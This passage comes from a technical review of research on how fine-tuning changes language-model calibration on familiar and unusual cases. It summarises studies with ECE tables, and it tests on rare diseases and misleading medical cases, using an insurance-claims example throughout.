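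*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) offers a possible mechanism for poor calibration on unfamiliar cases. It examined a model that was fine-tuned on pairs of questions from the website Quora and was far worse calibrated on paraphrases from Twitter. Fine-tuning had pushed examples from the training domain further apart in the model's internal representation and made examples from different domains much harder to tell apart. A model that represents an unfamiliar case much like a familiar one has little basis for assigning it lower confidence.

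Wang and colleagues supply two of the four measurements that the hypothesis needs, both taken after fine-tuning, one on cases like the training data and one on cases unlike them. They give no ECE for the original models, which may have been just as insensitive to difficulty as the fine-tuned ones. Comparing the six training sets partly makes up for this, since all six models started from the same weights.

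### Familiar to the model or typical of the caseload

This matters for training on standard cases because a pretrained model can probably decide many of them already. If a car won't start and the mechanic finds a dead battery, the model hardly needs training on the insurer's records to predict a new battery. Ten thousand such records would teach it little about repairs, but each would still raise its confidence.

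However, Wang and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model could answer them, while an insurer would sort claims by how often they occur. These groupings can differ. Suppose the insurer has an internal rule that it pays for a clutch only in the first 30,000 kilometres. Its files contain thousands of clutch claims, so they are typical of the caseload, but a model that has never seen the rule will get many of them wrong. Wang and colleagues would class those claims as unknown, so training on them should do less harm to calibration. Rainwater damage, by contrast, may be rare in the files but familiar from pretraining.

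An insurer could test the original model on a sample of past claims. If the model already decides 90% of them correctly, fine-tuning on all past claims resembles the runs in the experiment where most questions were already known to the model. Deleting the known claims does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. They then developed CogCalib, a training method that limits the model's confidence only on known examples.

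Stopping training early, before confidence climbs, can reduce accuracy on rare cases. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tracked BERT, an older language model, as it learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the training examples fit a shortcut, roughly that sentences sharing many words agree, but a small minority contradicted it. Average accuracy stopped improving around the fifth pass through the data, while accuracy on the minority kept rising until about the tenth. An office that stops training when average accuracy levels off could therefore stop before the model has learned the exceptions. The experiment measured accuracy and loss, so it doesn't show how the extra passes affected calibration.

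### Narrow and broad training data

Past decisions from a single department may also be too narrow, because they all pose the same kind of question. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) tested this with typed decision models. The study read the probabilities that Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, assigned to a numbered list of options. It then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of human-labelled data and compared each copy with the original.

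Li and Wagle's narrowest mixture, the "intent set", has 95,461 examples. About half are questions about what a customer wants, such as cancelling an order, and the rest are everyday reasoning questions from two other collections. They tested performance close to the training data on Banking77, in which the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. They tested performance further from the training data on the 231 public items of JevBench, a benchmark for typed decision models that includes yes-or-no checks, long policy documents and questions needing several steps.

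| Training data | Steps | Banking77 accuracy | JevBench accuracy | JevBench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 69.0% | 81.4% | 0.057 |
| Intent set, 3,000 examples | 100 | 74.6% | 77.5% | 0.092 |
| Intent set, all 95,461 examples | 2,984 | 76.7% | 74.9% | 0.134 |
| Intent and reasoning, 9,000 | 282 | 75.9% | 81.4% | 0.067 |
| Intent and reasoning, 21,000 | 657 | 74.8% | 78.8% | 0.094 |
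| Intent and reasoning, 30,000 | 938 | 74.0% | 77.1% | 0.094 |
| Intent, reasoning and long documents, 12,000 | 375 | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.070 |
| The same 12,000, with LoRA | 375 | 75.4% | 84.0% | 0.050 |

Training on the full intent set raised Banking77 accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered JevBench accuracy by 6.5 points. ECE on JevBench more than doubled, and the model's mean confidence in its wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.73. A bank that tested the model only on customer messages would have seen the clear improvement on Banking77 but not the worse results on JevBench.

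The individual errors may reflect what was missing or rare in the training data. The intent set contains no yes-or-no questions, and the fine-tuned model answered "yes" on 49 of the 74 yes-or-no items, up from 36, although "yes" was right on only 35. The average probability it gave to options such as "none of these" also fell, from 0.056 to 0.010. Such an option was the right answer in only 250 of the 95,461 training examples.

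The second habit matters most for atypical cases. In records where nearly every claim fits a standard category, a model has little chance to learn when no category fits. The model may need to answer that no category fits the rainwater claim, so that an adjuster will look at it.

Broader data reduced the harm. With 9,000 examples that included logic puzzles, yes-or-no checks and more cases where "none of the above" was right, the model kept its original JevBench accuracy, and its ECE rose only to 0.067. It also kept most of the gain on Banking77. But Li and Wagle call these comparisons exploratory because they chose the added data after studying the model's errors on the public JevBench items. An insurer couldn't choose data this way for kinds of claim it has not yet received, because it would have no errors to study.

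The mixtures also differ in the number of training steps. ECE was 0.092 after only 100 steps on intent data, higher than after 282 steps on the 9,000 broader examples, so longer training can't fully explain the difference. Training length also seems to matter, because ECE rose with further training on both kinds of data. No run used broad data for 2,984 steps, so the relative size of the two effects is unknown. A cleaner design would hold the number of steps constant, or report calibration for several amounts of training data, as *Confident in a Confidence Score* does.

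Training on more short reasoning examples also made the model worse on long documents. It got 23 of the 37 longest JevBench items right after training on 9,000 examples, but 17 after training on 30,000. It got 22 right after training on the 9,000 examples plus 3,000 questions about contracts and other long texts. Cases can evidently differ from the training data in length as well as subject.

### What the drift penalty does

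All the runs on different mixtures also included a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_w p_0(w)\,\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p_\theta(w)}$$

Here $p_0(w)$ is the original model's probability for the next token $w$, and $p_\theta(w)$ is the fine-tuned model's. The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Li and Wagle added this penalty to the usual loss on the recorded answers, with a weight $\lambda$ of 1.

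The penalty applies to the start of the reply, the text after the answer, and the total probability of all valid options. It does not constrain how the model divides that total among the options, and this division determines the model's confidence in a decision. The intent set could therefore make the model overconfident despite the penalty.

Li and Wagle varied both the penalty and the training method on the 12,000 examples with long documents. When they trained all the weights, ECE was 0.070 with the full penalty and between 0.084 and 0.091 with a weaker one or none. With LoRA, ECE was 0.050 with the full penalty and 0.070 without it. LoRA with the full penalty thus removed the small calibration loss that this mixture had caused. Li and Wagle did not try LoRA on the intent set, so it is not known whether the combination would also undo the much larger loss from that data.

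All of these runs used a single random seed, and 231 items are few for measuring calibration. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.120 for one of its own models on the 111 hard public items of JevBench, with a 95% interval from 0.079 to 0.208. Two nearly identical training runs in that paper differed by 6.3 points in accuracy on the same items. With this much noise, the difference between 0.050 and 0.057 is too small to interpret. The rise to 0.134 after training on the full intent set is more convincing, because confidence in wrong answers also rose and the shorter run on intent data moved in the same direction.

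### When fine-tuning improves calibration

The smaller model in the same experiments, Qwen3-0.6B, became better calibrated. Its ECE on JevBench was 0.278 before fine-tuning, 0.204 after fine-tuning on the full intent set, and between 0.088 and 0.118 after fine-tuning on the broader mixtures. The intent set improved its calibration even though its JevBench accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. This model started out so badly calibrated that almost any training on decisions could help, whereas the 4B model's calibration had little room to improve and more room to worsen.

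The effect of fine-tuning on calibration also depended on the original model for *EO-Jev*, a typed decision model for satellite images. The 2026 paper on it compares calibration before and after fine-tuning, on tasks inside and outside the training domain, as the four measurements require. Calibration improved most on tasks where accuracy also improved most, especially those where the original model had been both inaccurate and overconfident. Where calibration got worse, the cause was systematic overconfidence.

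Even the 4B model didn't always become overconfident on unfamiliar material. Qwen3.5-4B can also read images, so Li and Wagle tested it on two sets of questions about pictures before and after fine-tuning it on the text-only intent set. On MMBench, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1% and ECE stayed at 0.014. On the harder MMStar, ECE was 0.090 before and 0.093 after. The damage on JevBench seems to come from specific habits, such as favouring "yes", which do harm only on questions where they can affect the answer.

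Li and Wagle report calibration on JevBench, the unfamiliar data, before and after fine-tuning. For Banking77, the familiar data, they report accuracy but no separate ECE, so it is unclear whether the 4B model's overconfidence grew more on JevBench than on bank messages. JevBench is also an imperfect stand-in for atypical cases, because most of its items are different tasks, while the rainwater claim is an unusual example of the same task.

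### A language missing from the data

Translated questions come closer to presenting the same task in an unusual form. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three open models on general instructions, mostly in widely used languages. They tested the models on one exam translated into 42 languages and another translated into 29. Each exam has the same questions in every language, so harder questions can't explain a difference between languages.

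The fine-tuning data contains no Yoruba, a West African language. Measurements from before and after fine-tuning show that accuracy on the Yoruba questions stayed the same while confidence rose, as the hypothesis predicts for unusual cases.

But calibration also got worse in the other languages, including those in the training data, so part of the effect is a general rise in confidence. The average ECE across all languages also depended heavily on the model and the data. On the 42-language exam, Gemma2-2B's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.185 after fine-tuning on one set of instructions and to 0.317 after fine-tuning on another. Mistral-7B's rose from 0.041 to at most 0.066, and on the 29-language exam it fell from 0.150 to about 0.13.

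*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) tested seven ways of tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eleven datasets. Tuning tended to make the model underconfident on the classes it had trained on and overconfident on new ones. Methods that used the original CLIP as a teacher gave fairly reliable confidence on new classes, which fits the idea that staying close to the original model protects calibration.

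### Confident errors on external test sets

An office that skips review above a set confidence needs to know how many of the unreviewed decisions are wrong. Weng and colleagues at PayPal measured this for a two-billion-parameter typed decision model. They had fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 public decisions, and counted an answer as decided if its confidence was at least 0.9.

On a test set of 7,371 items, the model decided 27.0% of cases and got 4.2% of those wrong. But up to 31% of these items shared templates with training data. On 4,403 items from external sources, the model decided 19.1% of cases and got 7.7% of those wrong, with a 95% interval from 6.0% to 9.7%.

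The gap is probably wider than these two figures show, because the larger set seems to include the external items. If it does, the other 2,968 items account for about 19 errors in some 1,150 confident decisions, an error rate of about 1.6%. An office that tested its model on cases much like its training data could therefore expect a fifth as many confident errors as it would meet on outside cases.

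The same threshold gave different levels of safety on different kinds of case. The model's confidence did respond to the external material, since it decided a smaller share of those cases. As a result, the number of confident errors per thousand cases rose less than the error rate did, from about 11 on the full set to about 15 on the external items. The error rate of 7.7% does not prove overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model whose accepted answers all had a confidence of 0.92 would be wrong on 8% of them.

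Weng and colleagues also kept one family of tasks, one topic (healthcare administration) and one language (Spanish) out of the training data. The model's ECE on these was between 0.041 and 0.056, compared with 0.021 on the full test set. Its accuracy was between 86% and 91%, well above its average of roughly 70% on the full set, so harder questions can't explain the higher ECE. Small samples might explain it, because they tend to inflate ECE even for a well-calibrated model.

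Weng and colleagues tested the two-billion-parameter model on familiar and unfamiliar cases only after fine-tuning, so its higher error rate on external cases may have existed before fine-tuning.

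## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Only a comparison with the original model can show whether fine-tuning caused errors like those of PayPal's model. Several groups have made such comparisons. Fine-tuning made confidence much less reliable in some of them and removed most of the original model's overconfidence in others. Li and Wagle found both effects in one study.

### The 216 comparisons

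*Confident in a Confidence Score* reports the largest set of comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned six open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage, and solving school mathematics problems. They scored the outputs with twelve confidence measures, for a total of 216 combinations of model, task and measure. They found that calibration got worse in 112 combinations (43 of them significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). They conclude that one cannot predict from the original model whether fine-tuning will improve or worsen calibration.

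A translation can be partly right, so the researchers did not use ECE, which needs answers that are simply right or wrong. They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discard outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. The area $A$ under this curve is large if the least confident outputs are also the worst:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{confidence}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

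The perfect curve discards outputs in order of their true quality. A PRR of 1 means the outputs were discarded in that order, 0 means the order was no better than chance, and a negative value means it was worse.

Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first and third are wrong. Half of the answers are right. If the least confident answers are discarded first, two thirds of the remaining answers are right after one discard, half are right after two, and the one answer left after three is right. These four proportions average 0.667. The perfect order would discard both wrong answers first and average 0.792, and random discarding averages 0.5. The PRR is therefore (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57.

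If fine-tuning raises the four confidences to 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and leaves the answers unchanged, the PRR stays at 0.57. But mean confidence rises from 75% to 97.5%, while accuracy stays at 50%. PRR, like AUROC, measures ranking, so the 216 comparisons cannot show whether confidence rose above accuracy.

Another reason for the nearly even split is that every negative change was counted as a decline. Some of the twelve measures, such as token entropy, rise when a model is less confident, so their PRR values are mirrored, as an appendix explains. For one small model, BART, on translation, the PRR of token probability rose by 0.209 and that of token entropy fell by 0.208. Both changes reflect the same improvement in ranking, but they were counted as one gain and one loss. With the signs aligned, the published changes come to about 150 improvements and 66 declines.

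About 50 of those declines are in mathematics, and nearly all the rest come from one model on translation. The mathematics results may mean little because, before fine-tuning, each model has the same PRR on every measure, apart from the sign, and no variation between runs. This would happen if the original models solved none of the problems, which would leave no right answers to rank above the wrong ones. The researchers warn that confidence may not be meaningful before a model has learned the task, so they also compared each model after its first pass through the training data with the finished model. PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, again without aligned signs, but only two of these declines were significant. With three runs per combination, the test could easily have missed smaller declines.

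When Llama 3.1-8B was trained on the passage questions beyond the first pass, on 51% of answers token confidence rose while quality fell, and on 12% the reverse happened. Confidence measured by agreement between repeated outputs tended to err in the other direction, falling on answers that had improved. The same fine-tuned model could therefore look overconfident by one measure and underconfident by the other.

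The researchers did not test unusual cases separately, but they checked whether two small models were more confident on inputs that resembled their training data. For BART on mathematics, the PRR between confidence and similarity was 0.12 to 0.32, so confidence was slightly higher on more similar problems. For Flan-T5, it was close to zero on mathematics and mostly negative on translation. An office would want a model to be less confident on atypical claims, far from its training data. But the researchers did not report how quality changed with distance from the training data, so BART's confidence may not have fallen far enough.

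### From base model to assistant

The evidence of harm is more consistent for general instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, using the same bare prompt for both.

| Model | Accuracy, base and tuned | ECE, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8%, 68.8% | 0.066, 0.118 |
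| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0%, 78.6% | 0.057, 0.080 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7%, 69.8% | 0.043, 0.240 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4%, 82.1% | 0.040, 0.113 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5%, 57.0% | 0.062, 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0%, 74.4% | 0.103, 0.223 |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six pairs. Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, raised ECE by another 2.7 points on average. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when the researchers asked them to state their confidence. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on the measure, when the prompt presented it as their own instead of the user's.

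The harm ranges from 2 points of ECE for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma. The comparison cannot isolate the cause of this variation, because developers combine several kinds of training to make an assistant. Even so, an organisation that fine-tunes an assistant model on its own records will often start with an overconfident one.

### Repairing an overconfident model

One step in making an assistant is preference training. People choose the better of two replies, and training makes the preferred one more probable. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trace much of the overconfidence to this step. If 60 out of 100 people prefer a reply, a calibrated model would favour it with a probability of 0.6, but preference training tends to push the probability much higher. The researchers argue that this effect carries over to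 multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-trained models, each on 3,000 questions from three collections covering general knowledge, medicine and school science. They tested the models on new questions from the same collections and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. The table gives averages over the four models.

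| Training | Accuracy, familiar collections | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | ECE, familiar collections | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 57.8% | 68.1% | 0.174 | 0.118 |
| Then fine-tuning on answers | 60.0% | 72.8% | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| Or fine-tuning on questions and answers | 77.9% | 72.2% | 0.083 | 0.075 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers reduced calibration error by about three quarters on the familiar datasets and by nearly two thirds on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy rose on both. This is direct evidence that domain fine-tuning can help an insurer that starts from an overconfident assistant model, including on questions from outside the training data.

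In the third row, the models also learned to predict the text of the questions. This raised accuracy on the familiar collections by another 18 points but did not raise it on ARC-Challenge. Calibration error (ECE) on ARC-Challenge was almost twice as high as after training on answers alone, even though the training penalized poor calibration. An office that picked the version with the higher accuracy on familiar questions would get less well-calibrated confidence on unfamiliar ones and no more correct answers. But ECE rose by 0.038 on the familiar collections and 0.033 on ARC-Challenge, so the extra training harmed calibration about equally on both.

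Xiao and colleagues explain the two outcomes with an accuracy threshold, defined as the highest accuracy a model can reach while perfectly calibrated. Training can improve accuracy and calibration together until the model reaches this threshold, after which improving one worsens the other. Nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real model in advance, so an insurer can't yet use the theory to decide when to stop training.

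### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Organisations can also train on past decisions by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and a decision, and receives a reward of 1 if the decision matches the record and 0 otherwise. Training then makes rewarded replies more likely. A correct decision receives the same reward at confidence 0.6 as at 0.99, so the reward does not encourage the model to report doubt.

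Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of two tasks, they trained on 500 examples and tested on the same dataset and on another one. For answering commonsense questions, they trained on CommonsenseQA and also tested on OpenBookQA. For judging whether a user's prompt is safe, they trained on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and also tested on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution. The table gives averages over the three models before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

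| Test set | Accuracy: before, supervised, reinforcement | ECE in points: before, supervised, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (familiar) | 75.0%, 76.3%, 79.8% | 22.6, 7.4, 18.7 |
| OpenBookQA (unfamiliar) | 86.3%, 86.9%, 91.1% | 12.3, 4.6, 7.7 |
| OpenAI moderation (familiar) | 79.4%, 86.5%, 88.5% | 19.3, 4.2, 11.3 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | 79.8%, 83.0%, 84.6% | 18.9, 9.0, 15.3 |

Reinforcement learning gave the highest average accuracy on every dataset, and supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest ECE. After reinforcement learning, accuracy and ECE added up to 98–100% on all four datasets, which means the models gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1. The sums were almost as high before training, so reinforcement learning left the models' extreme confidence in place, and ECE fell only because the models got more answers right.

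Yaldiz and colleagues then looked for the source of this confidence. They sampled 64 replies per question from the original models and found that the final decision had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of replies. Rewards can only favour replies that the model already produces, and almost none of these expressed doubt. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on one case with reasoning from another case that led to the opposite decision, the model switched its decision at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The final probability evidently measures how clearly the written reasoning points to a decision. If a model wrote a fluent but mistaken argument for rejecting the rainwater claim, it would probably still give "reject" a probability near 1.

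This finding also complicates the comparison. The models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before deciding, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning gave only the decision. If the original models also reasoned when the researchers measured their confidence, some of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning could come from leaving out the reasoning. Testing the original models without reasoning would separate the effect of leaving it out from the effect of the training.

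Reinforcement learning can also increase a model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with reinforcement learning raised its mean confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model's reasoning improved, but it also became too confident in its wrong answers.

### Fine-tuning on noisy outcomes

The largest improvement in calibration comes from predicting whether a reader will like or dislike another reader's comment, which no model can do with certainty. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reader's earlier reactions to comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, and asked it to predict the next one. The training set had 57,185 reactions from 3,247 readers, and the test set had 13,759 reactions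 from different readers.

Before fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Ministral 3 family was right 53.6% of the time, less often than a simple formula based on the reader's past share of likes. Its mean confidence was almost the same on right answers (0.75) as on wrong ones (0.72). After one pass through the training data, accuracy rose to 75.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.200 to 0.006. Mean confidence rose to 0.78 on right answers and fell to 0.66 on wrong ones.

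The cross-entropy argument predicts this result, because similar readers react differently to similar comments, and training on such conflicting records keeps the model's confidence down. The model also saw each record only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual reactions. Insurance decisions may be less noisy, especially on standard claims, and repeated training on them could have a different effect.

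Fine-tuning also improved how the model's confidence changed with the amount of information it had. When given a longer history of a reader's reactions, the original model became more accurate but less confident, while the fine-tuned model became more accurate and more confident. The fine-tuned model was therefore less confident about readers with short histories, as an insurer would want it to be about claims with little documentation. The study does not show whether this also holds for atypical readers. Schwager and colleagues removed the most active fifth of readers and everyone with fewer than four reactions, and they name unfamiliar data as an open problem.

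### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Research on image classification also supports fine-tuning. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying mammograms, chest X-rays and wildlife-camera photographs. They tested the models under real changes, such as a different scanner, hospital or region. Models fine-tuned from foundation models, which had already been trained on very large general datasets, were substantially better calibrated under these changes than models trained from scratch. A further test showed that the advantage came from the earlier training, not the models' larger size.

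This result is compatible with the evidence of harm because the two kinds of study use different baselines. A foundation model could become less well calibrated during fine-tuning and still be better calibrated than a model trained from scratch. The study is useful to a hospital choosing between those two options. However, it does not show how fine-tuning changed the foundation model, because Roschewitz and colleagues did not test the model on the tasks before fine-tuning it.

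### Why the results differ

Differences in calibration before fine-tuning explain much of the disagreement. The models studied by Xiao, Yaldiz, Schwager and their colleagues were all clearly overconfident at the start, so training on correct answers could reduce that overconfidence. The base models in the MMLU comparison started with low ECE and had more room to get worse. However, fine-tuning does not always make a well-calibrated model overconfident. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Arabic made well-calibrated models spread their probability more evenly over the options, with almost no gain in accuracy.

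The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, has no consistent effect on calibration. In *HypeLoRA* (2026), a comparison on standard language tasks, LoRA had the lower ECE on two datasets and full fine-tuning on two others. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a large difference in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning gave a mean confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.018, while two versions of LoRA gave mean confidences of 0.76 and 0.80 and ECEs of about 0.15. The more confident model was better calibrated because its accuracy was about as high as its confidence, so high confidence alone is not evidence that fine-tuning harmed calibration.

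The same study measured calibration separately on examples that divided human annotators. With the smaller version of LoRA, ECE was 0.289 on these contested examples and 0.055 on clear ones, compared with 0.045 and 0.013 after full fine-tuning. Contested examples are ambiguous but not necessarily atypical. Still, the result shows that the training method can affect calibration much more on one group of cases than on another.

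The amount of training data may matter too. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested Llama-2-7B on six reasoning benchmarks and found that, after fine-tuning, the model was most prone to overconfidence on the benchmark with the smallest training set. This fits the theoretical link between scarce data and overconfidence, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test sets

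Most of these studies, including the 216 comparisons, the MMLU comparison and the Luxembourgish study, report only averages over usual and unusual cases. Xiao and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues come closer to the four measurements needed to test the hypothesis, because they tested models on familiar and unfamiliar datasets before and after training.

The moderation results of Yaldiz and colleagues allow the fairest comparison because, before training, the models were about equally accurate on the familiar dataset and XSTest (79.4% and 79.8%) and about equally miscalibrated (19.3 and 18.9 points of ECE). Supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE by 15.0 points on the familiar dataset but by only 9.9 on XSTest, which left ECE nearly 5 points higher on XSTest.

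The gap appeared in all three models. Much of it probably comes from accuracy, which rose by 7.1 points on the familiar dataset but by only 3.2 on XSTest. The models learned less that helped with the unfamiliar prompts, and their confidence did not fall enough to make up for it.

Xiao and colleagues did not find the same widening. After fine-tuning on answers, their models were about equally well calibrated on the familiar collections and on ARC-Challenge. In both studies, the unfamiliar cases come from a different dataset, which, like JevBench, is an imperfect substitute for a single organisation's rare cases.

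## Tests on unusual medical cases

Medical tests resemble the rainwater claim more closely than a second dataset does, because they present an unusual patient within a familiar task. Researchers have tested models on both invented and real patients. Some cases involve a rare disease, some have evidence that is hard to interpret, and others were written to mislead. Overconfidence on rare diseases bears more directly on the hypothesis than overconfidence on trick questions, because few people write insurance claims to trick a language model.

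### Questions with a familiar wrong answer

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in which familiar cues point to a wrong answer. In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the possible answers include a brain bleed. Medical texts often mention the two together, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still suspected one because the patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, was abnormal, as it would be for anyone without a brain. The doctor should first ask for more history, because the patient's lethargy might be long-standing.

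Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best-scoring models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%) and o1 (48%). These models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date.

The models probably had the medical knowledge they needed. A question entered the set only if most of a panel of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it. The 20 questions that most of the five physicians got wrong were also not especially hard for DeepSeek-R1, the best model. It averaged 51% on them, almost the same as on the whole set, while the physicians averaged 36%. Twenty questions are too few for a precise figure, but questions seem to have been hard for DeepSeek-R1 and for the physicians for different reasons.

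Kim and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident. They asked each question 15 times, varying the patient's age by up to ten days, and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident. However, where possible, the researchers set the models to always pick the most probable next token, so 15 nearly identical prompts would tend to produce the same answer even when another answer was almost as probable. This could have exaggerated the overconfidence.

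The medically tuned models Medalpaca and Meditron scored close to 0%. Random guessing would have done better, so the models probably failed to choose an option on most questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the scores to tangential reasoning. The scores are weak evidence about calibration, because without a usable answer there is no confidence to compare with accuracy.

### Misleading evidence about common diseases

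*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, can be misled in a similar way. The dataset has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 common diseases. Each pair consists of a control case and a version in which the researchers replaced only the evidence that distinguishes the disease from its closest alternative, so that the alternative became the correct diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them valid.

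GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the control cases correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the old diagnosis in 52%, gave the new one in 29% and named some other disease in the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis in 61% of the altered cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%.

Rarity can't explain these errors, because the diseases are common. General difficulty probably doesn't explain them either, because the models had solved almost identical cases. Ambiguity may have contributed, because Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom two diseases were nearly equally probable in the source data. This choice probably also kept the scores on the control cases low.

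In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive symptoms. A model could fail on the rainwater claim in the same way, by registering the dead control unit but missing the camera cable, and would then have little reason to lower its confidence. This could plausibly lead to confident errors, but the study did not measure confidence. The study also tested five medically tuned models, which repeated the old diagnosis between 37% and 66% of the time. Without results for the general models they came from, we cannot tell whether medical training made this worse.

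### Rare diseases

The most direct test of rarity uses published records of real patients. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (*One Score, Two Decisions*, 2026) sampled 2,000 of these records, each containing a confirmed diagnosis and a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature. They compared diseases that affect at least 1 in 100,000 people ("less rare") with those that affect fewer ("ultra-rare"). For each patient, each language model listed five possible diseases and stated its confidence in each. The table gives the share of patients whose confirmed disease was the model's first answer.

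| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medically tuned) | 36.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medically tuned) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Search of disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, ECE rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. Adding accuracy to ECE, as with Wang and colleagues' science questions, suggests mean confidence of about 83% on the first group and 77% on the second. These figures are rough because Jiang and colleagues computed ECE with a slightly different rule for correct answers. Still, accuracy fell by about 36 points, while confidence probably fell by only a few. This is strong evidence that a model can be much more overconfident on rare cases. It doesn't show an effect of medical fine-tuning,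 because Qwen2.5-VL-32B is a general model.

The same model's stated confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones well on ultra-rare diseases, with an AUROC of 0.905. The AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.79 on the less rare diseases to 0.36 on the ultra-rare ones, which is worse than chance. A hospital deciding which ultra-rare cases to review would have done better to choose them at random than to use token probabilities.

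Even perfect ranking could not have made this model's ultra-rare diagnoses safe to accept. Out of 1,000 patients, it would diagnose about 43 correctly. If the hospital accepted the 100 most confident diagnoses without review, at most 43 of them could be right. More generally, if a model is right on a share $p$ of all cases and an office accepts a share $c$ of its answers, then

$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers}\le\min\left(1,\frac{p}{c}\right)$$

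Recalibration can lower stated confidence to match accuracy, but it cannot add correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was accurate enough on ultra-rare diseases that this limit no longer ruled out a safe tenth. The limit therefore comes from weak models' low accuracy on rare cases, and better models can remove it.

### Rarity and difficulty

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the ultra-rare cases were harder to diagnose from the findings. They wrote the search program in the last row of the table, which compares a patient's findings with published profiles of 8,553 diseases. It was right on 25.6% of ultra-rare patients, not far below its 31.4% on the others. The findings therefore often contained enough information to identify the disease, even when the small language models failed.

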